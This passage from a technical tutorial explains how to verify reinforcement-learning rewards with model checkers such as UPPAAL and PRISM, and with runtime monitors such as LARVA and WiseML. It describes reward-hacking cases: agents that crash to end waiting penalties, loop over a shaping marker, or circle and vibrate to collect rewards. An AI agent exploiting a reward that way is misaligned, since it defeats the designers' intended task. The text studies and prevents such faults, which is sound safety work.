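| No invariant on Slow | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Guard c ≥ 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Guard c > 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reward +1 in Stuck | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the three queries detects the last fault, which gives the agent a reward for being stuck, because they check only when the automaton enters a location, not the reward it gives there. The designer needs another property, such as `A[] Car.Stuck imply stuck_reward == -1`.

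Behrmann and colleagues demonstrate a similar gap with their model of trains that share a bridge. They change one index so that the controller reads the second train in the queue instead of the first. This violates only the properties stating that an approaching train eventually crosses the bridge. Without those properties, the model would have passed the check even though the train at the head of the queue waited forever.

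A planted fault may go undetected because it has no effect, rather than because a property is missing. For example, changing the guard from c ≥ 3 to c = 3 has no effect in the correct stuck-car model, because the invariant prevents c from exceeding 3 in Slow. The designer has to work out whether an undetected fault affects any reward before she writes another property.

### The arithmetic of Gu's reward automaton

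Gu describes an automaton for safety, progress and comfort. Rewards from normal driving can leave its weighted sum positive when the car enters S4, the unsafe location, which violates the query requiring the sum to be zero or less there.

Suppose each reward rises at a rate of one while the car drives normally for T units of time, and the safety reward, sa, then falls at the same rate during D units in danger. With weights w1 for safety, w2 for comfort and w3 for progress, the sum is

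w1(T − D) + (w2 + w3)T

This is zero or less only when D ≥ T(w1 + w2 + w3)/w1. With equal weights, D must be at least 3T, so after seven units of normal driving the car must spend 21 units in danger before the query's condition is met. A larger weight on safety shortens this time but can't reduce it below T.

If UPPAAL still reported that the query holds, the designer should suspect that the model either resets the rewards on entering S4 or never reaches S4. The second cause is plausible when a safety shield restricts the car. In the setting Gu chose for training, none of the 100 simulated runs under the shield came within the unsafe distance. A query about S4 could pass vacuously in such a model, so the designer should first run `E<> RA.S4` to check that S4 is reachable.

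The collision rule divides the safety reward, sa, by a number such as 100, which can turn a negative total positive. Suppose the car drives normally for 7 units and then spends 57 in danger. This makes sa −50 and the other two rewards 7 each, so the unweighted sum is −36. If the car then crashes, dividing sa by 100 raises it to −0.5 and the sum to 13.5.

Fixing the problem on entry can make the collision rule worse. If the model resets all three rewards to 0 whenever the car enters S4, the weighted sum starts at 0 and falls, as the query requires. But sa then becomes negative immediately after entry, so every later crash in S4 raises sa.

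Both results depend on details that Gu does not specify. Different starting values or a reset could keep the sum from being positive on entry, and applying the division only to positive values of sa would prevent a crash from raising a negative value. A shield against collisions would make the rule irrelevant, but Gu also trained agents without one.

A designer can test the rule directly by storing the whole-number copy of sa just before each collision as `beforeCrash` and setting a flag, `crashed`, in the state immediately after it:

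`E<> (crashed and beforeCrash < 0)`

`A[] crashed imply iSa < beforeCrash`

The reachability query checks whether the model includes a crash with a negative safety reward. If it passes, the second query fails under the division rule and returns a run in which the agent gains by crashing. Subtracting a fixed amount instead of dividing makes the second query pass, and the reachability query shows that this pass isn't vacuous, because the model does include such a crash.

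## Checking what the reward adds up to over an episode

Every property so far concerns a single state of the model or the change between consecutive readings. But training maximizes the return, the sum of rewards over a whole episode, so a reward function can satisfy all these properties and still give the wrong behaviour the highest return.

### Waiting or crashing

Suppose a car stands behind an obstacle that blocks the only road to its destination. Each step of waiting costs 1, and a collision costs 50 and ends the episode. Step-level properties find no fault here, because both rewards are negative and a collision is fifty times worse than a step of waiting. But if the obstacle never moves, waiting forever gives a return of

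−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Waiting forever | Crashing at once | Better return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −20 | −50 | Waiting |
| 0.98 | −50 | −50 | Tie |
| 0.99 | −100 | −50 | Crashing |

Gu warns of this mistake: once the accumulated waiting penalty exceeds the collision penalty, training may teach the car to drive into the obstacle.

The reward automata don't contain γ, which is usually one of the training program's settings. Someone who raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead reverses the preference between waiting and crashing without changing the reward. The reversal also depends on episode length. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for crashing only if the episode lasts at least 69 steps, so trial episodes of 60 steps would not reveal the problem.

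The simplest repair is to make the collision penalty larger than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, it must exceed the total step penalty for waiting until the time limit. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid world where the two are equal: the penalty is 1 per step and 100 for a collision, and an episode ends after 100 steps. Doubling the time limit without changing the collision penalty could make colliding early score better than waiting.

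Another repair removes the dependence on γ. Crashing is attractive because it ends the episode and with it the waiting penalty. If the designer also applies that penalty to the steps a crashed car skips, crashing immediately is always 49 points worse than waiting.

### A loop worth more than the finish

In the second example, a robot earns 2 for reaching a marker and loses 1 for going back. The finish is five steps beyond the marker and pays 40. All the signs are right, but the robot can step back and forth over the marker forever. At γ = 0.99, this loop is worth

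2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50.8

Passing the marker once and then finishing is worth 2 + 0.99⁵ × 40, or about 40.0. At γ = 0.98 the loop would be worth only 25.8, so the robot would do better to finish.

In an early experiment with a simulated bicycle, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball to collect that reward repeatedly and never tries to score.

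A designer might reward the robot only the first time it reaches the marker. This removes the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the direct route reaches the finish after five steps, while a detour passes the marker after four steps and reaches the finish after eight. The direct route is worth 38.0 and the detour 38.8, so the robot takes the detour.

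Raising the penalty to 2 for going back doesn't quite remove the loop either. The penalty always comes one step after the reward, so it is discounted slightly more, and the loop still has a return of about 1. The rewards have to include γ for the two to cancel exactly.

### Potential-based shaping

The marker reward is a shaping reward, like the points for hitting targets in the boat race. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

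F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the marker has a potential of 2 and the state before it has a potential of 0. At γ = 0.99, reaching the marker earns 0.99 × 2 − 0 = 1.98, and going back earns 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −2. The second reward comes a step later, so it is discounted to −1.98. The loop therefore totals zero however often the robot repeats it, and going to the finish is again the robot's best choice.

The cancellation works for every route. If we add up the discounted shaping rewards over N steps, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except for the first and the last:

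F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(N−1)F_(N−1) = γ^N φ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, or if the episode never ends and γ^N shrinks towards 0, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed not to make a worse policy look best is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. A one-time bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but its designer has to show that it is.

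The requirement that the final state have a potential of 0 is easy to miss. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. Suppose a car's potential is the number of metres it has driven, with no discounting, and the penalty for crashing is 50. A car that drives 80 metres and crashes receives 80 − 50 = 30, while a parked car receives 0. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the final step also subtracts the 80, and the car that crashes receives −50.

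Time limits cause the same problem, because they can end an episode in a state with any potential. Setting that potential to 0 restores the guarantee. However, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if the only task reward is for reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, however close the agent came. The paper's method leaves the final potentials unchanged.

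Correct shaping can also break step-level properties. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and a car crashes 60 metres short. Its potential rises from −60 to 0, so without discounting it receives a shaping reward of 60 and a collision penalty of 50, for a total of 10. This violates the property "a collision earns a negative reward", even though the shaping hasn't changed which policy is best. The designer should therefore keep the task reward and the shaping reward in separate variables and check the step-level properties on the task reward alone.

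The shaping reward also needs a simple check that a step towards the goal earns more than a step away from it. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues print one of their potentials as the distance to the goal, without a minus sign. Moving from five squares away to four would then earn the agent a shaping reward of about -1. This may be a misprint, and the theorem would still guarantee that the best policy stays the same under the conditions above, but the shaping would encourage the agent to move away from the goal while it learns.

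With Q-learning, the designer can initialize the Q-table with the shaping potentials instead of adding shaping rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the learner makes the same updates either way. With this initialization, the automata contain only the task reward, which makes them easier to check.

Potential-based shaping doesn't always speed up training by much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginally faster training for a humanoid robot, although the rewards were less sensitive to scaling than ordinary shaping rewards. The original guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, whereas many methods revise their guidance during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and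 Kudenko (2012) with extending the theory to potentials that vary over time, but this extension doesn't cover arbitrary bonuses that change during training.

### Adding up the reward in the model

A model checker can examine the total reward directly if the designer adds two integer variables to the model, `n` to count the steps and `total` to add up the rewards. The model stops after a fixed number of steps, and the property applies at that point.

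The reward in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, shows what such a check can find. The agent must reach a target by a deadline T, and arriving early should make no difference, so every run that meets the deadline should have a total reward of 10. The agent earns 1 for each step that brings it closer and 10 on arrival. After that, it receives negative rewards meant to cancel what it earned on the way. The printed formula for these is −S/(T − t + 1), where S is the sum of the rewards before arrival and t is the current step.

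For a target three moves away and a deadline of five steps, the formula gives:

| Step | Agent moves at once | Agent waits one step first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 (arrives) | 1 |
| 4 | −2/2 = −1 | 10 (arrives) |
| 5 | −2/1 = −2 | −2/1 = −2 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

The agent loses a point by arriving early. The property `A[] (n == 5 and reached) imply total == 10` would fail, and the model checker would return the first run as a counterexample. A step-level check would probably miss the fault, since each reward looks reasonable. The text suggests dividing S by the number of steps left on arrival, which would give −1 twice and a total of 10, the total assumed in the proof. The error may therefore be only in the formula, but a program that follows the formula would still contain the bug.

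When the totals work as intended, a policy's return shows how often it meets the requirement. In a second version of the reward, a run that meets the deadline totals 10 and any other run totals −10. A policy that succeeds with probability p then has a return of 20p − 10, so a policy within 1 point of the best return succeeds at most 5 percentage points less often than the best policy. In an experiment on positioning a motor, agents trained with the new reward met a deadline of 15 steps while avoiding the unsafe region in 86.5% of tests. The figure was 76.1% for a reward derived from a temporal-logic formula and 5.9% for one based on distance. With 30 steps, the first two rewards were practically equal, at 100% and 99.9%.

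Tracking the running total of rewards enlarges the search, and discounting enlarges it much more. If each step earns 0 or 1, twenty steps produce 21 different undiscounted totals. With discounting, the order of the rewards matters, and the roughly one million sequences can all have different totals. The designer then has to round the totals and allow for the rounding error.

The check can also stop too soon. Without discounting, the marker loop takes 83 steps to earn more reward than finishing, and at γ = 0.99 it takes about 150, so an 80-step check would miss the problem in both cases. The check should cover at least as many steps as the longest training episode.

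A query covers one run at a time, so it can't directly compare a run that finishes with one that doesn't. The designer can instead use `sup{n == 100 and !finished}: total` to find the largest total for a robot that hasn't finished after 100 steps. For the marker loop, that total is at least 50, compared with 42 for passing the marker and finishing.

### Searching for profitable cycles

A profitable cycle returns to its starting state with a positive total reward. The search for such cycles works without a time limit on the episode. The state has to include the locations of the reward automata, so that a bonus the agent can earn only once doesn't count as part of a cycle.

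In UPPAAL, the model can save a copy of its state at an arbitrary moment, set a variable `gain` to 0, and add each later reward to it. The property to check is `A[] back imply gain <= 0`, where `back` is true whenever the model returns to the saved state. The counterexample is a trip to the marker and back, with a gain of 1. This method works only for models that count steps in whole numbers, because UPPAAL can't store a clock's value in a variable.

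Saving a copy takes a lot of computation. A model with 10,000 states can produce 100 million pairs of current and saved states, each with many possible gains, so the designer usually has to limit the length of the cycles too. Exporting the states and transitions and running a graph algorithm on them can take less computation. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, for example, finds cycles with a negative total, so the designer first reverses the sign of every reward. For the same model with five transitions per state, the algorithm needs at most about 500 million basic operations.

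The search has several limits:

- It needs a model of how the agent's actions change the state. With free signals, the search reports cycles that no agent could follow.
- Some profitable cycles are intentional, such as a racing car earning points on every lap. The designer has to exclude cycles that make real progress.
- Discounting can make a losing cycle profitable. Rewards of 10 and then −10.05 add up to −0.05, but at γ = 0.99 they are worth about +0.05.
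- The waiting car has no profitable cycle at all. Waiting loses points, and the fault is that crashing ends the losses.

### Eight sanity checks for driving rewards

Comparing two well-chosen episodes by hand takes much less work than a search. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use such comparisons in eight sanity checks, which they applied to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 papers they could find on the subject at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added six from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily selected ten papers for closer study and got most of the missing details from the papers' authors.

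| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 rewards included shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank episodes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic case, but one car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of better lines |
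| Is an important outcome missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers left out relevant details |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The loophole check starts from the behaviour of a trained agent, but a designer can apply most of the other checks before training.

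The second check compares the returns of two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crashing car had the higher return.

For example, suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a one-kilometre trip, with partial progress counted proportionally, a collision subtracts 20 points, and a parked car gets 0. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30, which is more than the parked car gets. If the collision penalty is 100, the car that crashes gets 50 − 100 = −50 and correctly ranks below the parked car.

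The third check asks how much risk the corrected reward accepts. It looks for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p is 1/3. A car with this success rate completes one trip for every two crashes and drives an average of one kilometre per collision. The reward therefore favours driving over parking for any car with a higher success rate. For the reward to favour driving only above 100,000 kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be about 10 million, and training code that clips large rewards would reduce that penalty.

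None of the nine published rewards came close to meeting such a standard. Even under the strictest one, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

One objection is that a huge penalty teaches an untrained agent not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. They argue that the final reward should describe the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current agent drives.

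They calculate returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. Discounting can shift the comparison either way. It reduces the total penalty for a long wait, as in the obstacle example, but it also reduces the penalty for a crash at the end of a long, high-reward drive. A designer should repeat the comparison with the discount factor γ she will use in training.

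MoVEMo's reward would probably fail the first check. Knox and colleagues count a reward for staying near the middle of the lane as shaping, because it rewards a way of driving rather than an outcome. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping kept it separate from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

### Computing the best policy before training

If the designer knows the probabilities in the environment, she can calculate which policy the reward favours and then check how that policy behaves. She models the task as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state s′ for every state s and action a. A standard method, value iteration, repeats the following update for all states until the values settle:

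V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is then the best return any policy can achieve from s, and the action that gives the maximum is the best action in s. Once these actions are fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the model becomes a Markov chain. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm can compute, for example, the probability of ever colliding, using the query P=? [F collision].

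Suppose the obstacle on the blocked road has a probability q of clearing at each step, after which the car drives on and the episode ends. The value of waiting is

V = −1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

At γ = 0.99 and q = 2%, waiting is worth −33.6, so the best policy waits and the probability of a collision is 0. At q = 0.5%, waiting is worth −66.9, so the best policy crashes and the probability of a collision is 1. The best policy switches at a q of about 1%. The same reward is therefore safe on one road and dangerous on another, and a small error in estimating q can reverse the result of the check.

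A bad result is easy to interpret because no learning has taken place, so the fault must be in the reward or the model. If two actions are equally good, the designer has to check both, since training could settle on either. The main limit is the size of the task. The method is most useful on a small version that keeps the same conflicts between goals, because a designer who could calculate the best policy for the full task would hardly need to train an agent.

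### Checking a trained policy

Probabilistic model checkers can also examine a trained policy. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues extracted a Markov chain from an agent after 2,000 training episodes and used PRISM to calculate the agent's probability of reaching the goal. This tests the result of learning, including its imperfections, and comes too late to save training time.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended this approach to neural networks of any size. Their method starts at the initial state, gets the action probabilities from the network, and adds to the chain only the states the policy can reach. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.3 and that action leads to a given state with probability 0.2, the transition to that state through "up" has a probability of 0.06. Storm then checks the chain. The method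 requires discrete states and actions, and the policy must depend only on the current state.

In one test, an agent guided a chicken across a busy road. The trained policy reached the other side with a probability of 0.7, although the best possible policy in the model would have reached it with a probability of 1. The reward was 1 for each successful crossing, which is hard to misinterpret, so the shortfall came from learning. In another game, a climber had to avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 if the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 when Gross and Spieker included all the actions the policy might choose.

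Checking the best policy can't guarantee what an agent with a neural network and limited training time will learn. Checking a trained policy covers only that version of the network in that model of the environment, and further training can change its behaviour. Even a return close to the best possible one is weak evidence of safety. On the road where the obstacle has a 2% chance of clearing at each step, the best return is −33.6. A policy that crashes immediately in 2% of episodes and waits in the rest has a return of −33.9, which is within 1% of the best.

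## Carrying the verified reward into training

UPPAAL checks a model of the reward function, but the agent learns from rewards that a running program sends it. If the program and the model differ, the agent trains on unchecked rewards. MoVEMo tries to prevent this by generating the program from the model, using the monitoring tool LARVA.

### LARVA and its automata

LARVA is a runtime verification tool for Java programs. It checks a program while it runs instead of exploring every possible run in advance. Colombo, Pace and Schneider, in *Dynamic Event-Based Runtime Monitoring of Real-Time and Contextual Properties*, describe using it on a credit card payment system with over 26,000 lines of code, where one of its tasks was to ensure that no card number ended up in a log file.

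A LARVA user describes the desired behaviour as a DATE, short for "dynamic automaton with timers and events". It's dynamic because LARVA can create new copies of an automaton during a run, for example one for each user who logs in. Each transition is labelled event \ condition \ action. In one example, a successful login resets a timer t, and so does everything the logged-in user does afterwards. When t reaches 30 minutes, the event `t@30*60` occurs and the automaton enters a bad state. In another version, the same event logs the user out.

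The user also states which operations in the Java program count as events. Colombo and Pace write in *Runtime Verification using Larva* that an event can be the start or end of a method call, or an error. LARVA's compiler inserts code at those points. The program pauses at each event while the monitor takes its transitions, and then continues.

A DATE reacts to events differently from an automaton in UPPAAL. If several transitions are possible, UPPAAL explores them all, but LARVA takes the one with the highest priority in a fixed order. If none is possible, the DATE stays in its current state and can't block the event, whereas a UPPAAL automaton sometimes can.

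### The four translation rules

Mallozzi and colleagues translate the reward model with four rules:

| In UPPAAL | In LARVA |
|---|---|
| Channel | Event listener, triggered by values from the real or simulated environment |
| Guard | The same guard, as the transition's condition |
| Update | The same update, which can also run other code, such as a function that sends the reward |
| Clock | Timer |

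In the example with the threshold of 20, the edge `event? / x ≤ 20 / reward := 1` becomes `event / x ≤ 20 / agentReward(1)`. The function `agentReward` sends the reward to the agent instead of storing it in a variable. The environment automaton has no counterpart in LARVA because the simulator takes its place.

The rules don't cover everything a reward model may contain. In the stuck-car automaton, the edge from Slow to Stuck has no channel, and an invariant forces the automaton to take it after three seconds. Every LARVA transition needs an event, and DATEs have no invariants that force a move. A literal translation would leave nothing to trigger the edge, so the agent would never receive the penalty. The translation has to combine the guard and the invariant into a timer event:

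| From | To | LARVA transition |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Slow | `slow \ \ c.reset()` |
| Slow | Moving | `fast \ \` |
| Slow | Stuck | `c@3 \ \ stuckReward = -1` |
| Stuck | Moving | `fast \ \ stuckReward = 0` |

The repaired threshold model has a similar edge, which has no channel and leads out of the committed location Decide. There the translation can merge the two steps, since a LARVA condition can read the value that arrives with the event. Mallozzi and colleagues automated their translation, and their program may handle both cases, but the published rules don't.

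### Issuing rewards and blocking actions

Mallozzi and colleagues call this step "enforcing the reward function". In runtime verification, enforcement usually means intervening when a program is about to break a rule, but MoVEMo's monitor only issues rewards. If a car steers towards a wall, the monitor does not stop it, and the agent receives the damage penalty after the crash.

A later framework, WiseML, can block actions, as Gu's safety shields do. Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. WiseML examines each action before it reaches the environment. The designer writes rules such as "never step forward when facing water", and each rule gets its own monitor. A monitor only changes the reward in shaping mode, but in enforcing mode it also blocks the action and either substitutes one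 chosen by the designer or has the agent choose another.

The WiseML experiments used grid worlds where an agent had to turn on a light, go through a door and reach a goal without stepping into water. They covered five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, with 30 random maps for each size. On each map, the agent trained ten times with WiseML and ten times without.

With WiseML, the agent never stepped into the water. Without it, the agent drowned an average of 2,664 to 8,302 times, depending on the grid size, in the runs where it eventually learned the task. On the smallest grids, the agent learned the task in 96% of runs with WiseML and 78% of runs without it. On the largest grids, the figures were 66% and 2%.

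These figures overstate how much blocking alone helps with learning. Two of the five rules made the agent switch on the light or open the door, so WiseML did part of the task for it. The experiment also didn't separate the effects of blocking, substitute actions and extra penalties. The reported speed-up of up to 55% comes from the largest grids, where only six of the 300 runs without WiseML learned the task. The absence of drownings is a stronger result, though it depends on correctly written rules and, as the paper acknowledges, on perfect perception.

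WiseML also subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each attempted violation. A designer who used WiseML with a verified reward would have to add this penalty to the model and check the properties again.

### What the guarantee depends on

Even if every property passed for the right reason, the monitor's reward is guaranteed to meet the requirements only if the translation from model to monitor is faithful, the real signals stay within the modelled ranges, the model and monitor round them in the same way, events arrive in order and on time, and nothing changes the reward afterwards. Mallozzi and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the reward is "guaranteed to comply with the high-level requirements" because the monitor behaves like the verified model. They say that the translation preserves the model's behaviour but don't prove it.

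Because LARVA checks edges in a fixed order, a translation can preserve some UPPAAL results and not others. Suppose a location has one edge for x > 10 with a reward of −5, followed by another for x > 20 with a reward of −20. At a reading of 25, UPPAAL explores both edges, but LARVA always takes the first and gives −5. An "always" property that passed in UPPAAL still holds, because UPPAAL also checked the edge LARVA takes. But `E<> reward == -20` passes in UPPAAL even though the agent will never receive −20.

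Signals outside the model cause a different problem. A broken sensor may return NaN ("not a number"), which UPPAAL's whole numbers can't represent. In Java, both `x <= 20` and `x > 20` are false when x is NaN, so the monitor takes neither transition and issues no new reward. The training program may then wait forever or reuse the previous reward. Similarly, if a missing edge kept the UPPAAL environment from delivering a reading of 25, the real sensor will still deliver it.

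*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) includes a simple case of an unmodelled input. One kind of reward automaton had transitions for the numbers 1 to 3 and was tested with numbers up to 10. The agents learned the task for those three numbers and failed for all the others.

Rounding can change a reward even when every signal is in range. In the grid with positions in steps of 0.2, the road ends at −1 and 1, five steps either side of the middle. A car at 1.15 is off the road. Dividing by 0.2 gives 5.75, and rounding to the nearest integer gives 6, which is also off the road. But a Java cast to an integer drops the decimals and gives 5, so the monitor treats the car as still on the road. The same error occurs throughout a strip 0.2 wide beyond each edge.

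The designer should attach an event such as "new speed" to the end of the method that updates the speed, because at the start the monitor would read the old value. A reward can also arrive late if the monitor and the learner are separate programs. For example, if a car steers into a wall and the collision penalty arrives only after it then brakes, Q-learning will lower the value of braking. To avoid this, the training program should wait for each reward before it lets the agent act again.

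LARVA's timers pose a further risk because they measure real time rather than simulated time. Suppose a car should be penalized after being slow for three seconds, and each simulated step of 0.1 seconds takes 0.15 seconds to compute. The timer triggers the penalty after 20 steps, when the car has been slow for only two simulated seconds. If the simulator instead runs ten times faster than real time, the penalty doesn't start until the car has been slow for 30 simulated seconds. Colombo, Pace and Schneider also warn in *LARVA* that ordinary Java can't guarantee exact timing and that a monitor can slow down the program it watches. The designer can avoid these problems by sending the simulator's time with each event and using it in the conditions instead of a timer.

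### How clipping can reverse a preference

Even if the monitor is correct, later steps can change the reward. Some training programs clip rewards, replacing every value below −1 with −1 and every value above 1 with 1. This prevents very large rewards from destabilising learning.

For the car behind the obstacle, with its penalties of 1 per step of waiting and 50 for a collision, clipping turns the collision penalty into −1 and leaves the waiting penalty unchanged. If the obstacle never moves and γ = 0.95, the returns are:

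| Reward | Waiting forever | Crashing at once | Better return |
|---|---|---|---|
| As checked | −20 | −50 | Waiting |
| Clipped | −20 | −1 | Crashing |

After clipping, waiting carries a larger total penalty than crashing for any γ above 0, because the first step of waiting is already penalized as much as the crash. The clipped reward still satisfies the property "a collision earns a negative reward".

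Dividing every reward by 50 also keeps the values between −1 and 1 in this example, but it preserves the preference for waiting over crashing. Waiting forever is then worth −0.4 and crashing −1. Subtracting a running average of the rewards is riskier. If the average is −2, the reward for a step of waiting changes from −1 to +1, so the car gains by waiting.

A program that repeats each action for several steps can cause another error. If it passes on only the last of four rewards, the learner never receives a damage penalty from the second step. The designer should therefore model every operation between the monitor and the learner, then repeat the checks, including the comparisons between whole episodes, on the reward the learner receives.

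### Testing the reward that reaches the learner

Before a long training run, the designer can test these assumptions by sending the same events through the UPPAAL model and the training program and comparing the rewards. The tests below are a proposal based on how the two tools work; Mallozzi and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The old counterexamples make good first tests, since each describes a fault that the model once contained. For the cleaning robot, the test starts with a dirty floor, cleans it and then makes a spill. The learner should receive 1 and then 0. For the stuck car, the car drives normally for four seconds and then slows down. The test should check that the penalty starts at seven seconds, because checking only that a penalty eventually occurs would miss a timer that starts too early.

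Recorded traces cover more ordinary situations. The designer lets an untrained agent drive for 1,000 steps and logs every reading and reward. She then replaces the free signals in UPPAAL with an automaton that sends the recorded readings in order, and stores the logged rewards in an array. With `i` as the number of the current reading, counted from 0, she can check

`A[] Issued imply reward == logged[i]`

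`E<> (Issued and i == 999)`

The first query fails at the earliest reading where the two versions disagree. The second confirms that the model reaches the end of the recording, so the first can't pass just because the model got stuck. If the readings and the reward automata leave only one possible run, the search is short even for a long recording. The log should contain the raw readings as well as the rounded ones, because a comparison that starts from the monitor's rounded values can't detect a rounding error. An untrained agent may never leave the road on one side or drive at top speed, so the designer should add a few scripted runs that cover these cases.

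During training, she can turn the "always" properties into assertions, which are conditions that the program tests at every step. For the speed goal on a straight road, the assertion might be

`assert !(abs(speedError) > 10) || speedReward < 0`

where `||` means "or". The program should stop if an assertion fails. In the GPT-2 experiment, an assertion on the relation between score and reward could have stopped the run automatically.

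Assertions about the total reward should run where the learner stores it, after any clipping. Other assertions should check that each signal is a valid number within its modelled range. The program should also count how often each property's condition occurs, because a property passes without being tested if its condition never occurs.

Assertions cover only the runs that occur, so they can't replace the model check. They also can't disprove a property such as `E<> Car.Stuck`, since a location the car hasn't reached may still be reachable. But they test the actual reward in the actual environment, including situations the designer left out of the model.

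The designer should save the exact versions of the reward model, the monitor and the training settings she tested. If any of them changes, including γ, she should run the checks again.

### Letting the agent observe the automaton

A reward can be correct at every step and still be impossible for the agent to learn from. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, explain this with a robot on a 12×9 grid that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The robot earns 1 when it reaches the office with the coffee and 0 otherwise, and it observes only its position.

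In their example, the robot starts next to the coffee machine. It moves left to get the coffee, returns to its starting square and goes down two squares to the office. It should therefore go left the first time it is on the starting square and down the second time. A Q-table with one entry for each position and action can't store both preferences. If the robot always goes left from that square, it keeps returning to the coffee machine, and if it always goes down, it reaches the office without coffee.

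The automaton that issues the reward already records whether the robot has the coffee. If the agent can see this too, the 108 positions become 216 combinations of position and coffee, and the table can hold different moves for the same position with and without the coffee. The reward is then Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state the agent sees and the action it takes. Standard methods such as Q-learning assume this.

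Mallozzi and colleagues' list of the signals that the MoVEMo agent uses does not include the locations of the automata. The agent can work out some of the locations from its position, speed and sensors. But the reward also depends on how long the car has been slow and on the agent's previous steering action, and neither is on the list. Two situations with identical signals can therefore earn different rewards.

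Experiments with the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) test how much this matters. RML is a notation for allowed sequences of events, and it can store values such as counts. *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) connects RML to OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit of training environments. After every step, RMLGym sends an event to a monitor, waits for its verdict and converts the verdict into a reward. In the sample settings, the reward is 1 if a requirement is permanently satisfied, −1 if it is permanently violated and 0 if it is undecided. The agent receives the reward but doesn't see the monitor's state.

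Donnelly and colleagues added the monitor's state to what the agent observes. Their agent moves around a grid of letters and has to visit A, B, C and D in that order. Visiting a letter out of order ends in failure, so stepping onto C is right if the agent has already visited A and B, and wrong otherwise. They trained three agents with Q-learning for 1,000 episodes and measured success over the most recent 50:

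| Agent | Sees the monitor's state | Bonus for progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RML reward machine | Yes | Yes | Learned to succeed every time |
| The same without the bonus | Yes | No | Learned to succeed every time, slightly earlier |
| RMLGym | No | No | Did not learn the task reliably |

With the RML reward machine, the agent earned 100 for completing the task and lost 40 for failing. It also received a bonus of 10 for each change in the monitor's state, plus 2 for each new combination of monitor state and position. The agent without the bonus still learned the task, so the bonus can't explain the difference from RMLGym. Donnelly and colleagues show the success rates in a graph and don't give exact percentages for RMLGym.

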